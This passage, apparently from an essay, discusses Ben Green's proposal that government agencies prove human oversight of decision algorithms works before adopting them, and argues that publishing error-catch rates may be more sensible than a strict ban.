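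Human review sometimes works. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. People also tend to improve the results when they are better at the task than the AI, as in the experiment with pictures of birds. Green doesn't recommend leaving decisions to the machine, because removing the reviewer would not fix a bad algorithm.

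Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without both the evidence and approval.

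That standard could lead to worse decisions. In the worked example, engineers catch only 40% of the tool's errors, which is hard to describe as oversight that works, yet their decisions are right far more often with the tool than without it. A strict regulator might still forbid the tool. It would be more sensible to require the firm to publish both figures and stop citing the engineer's approval as its protection against the errors she misses. The firm would then need another protection against those errors, such as a limit on what a single approval can roll back.
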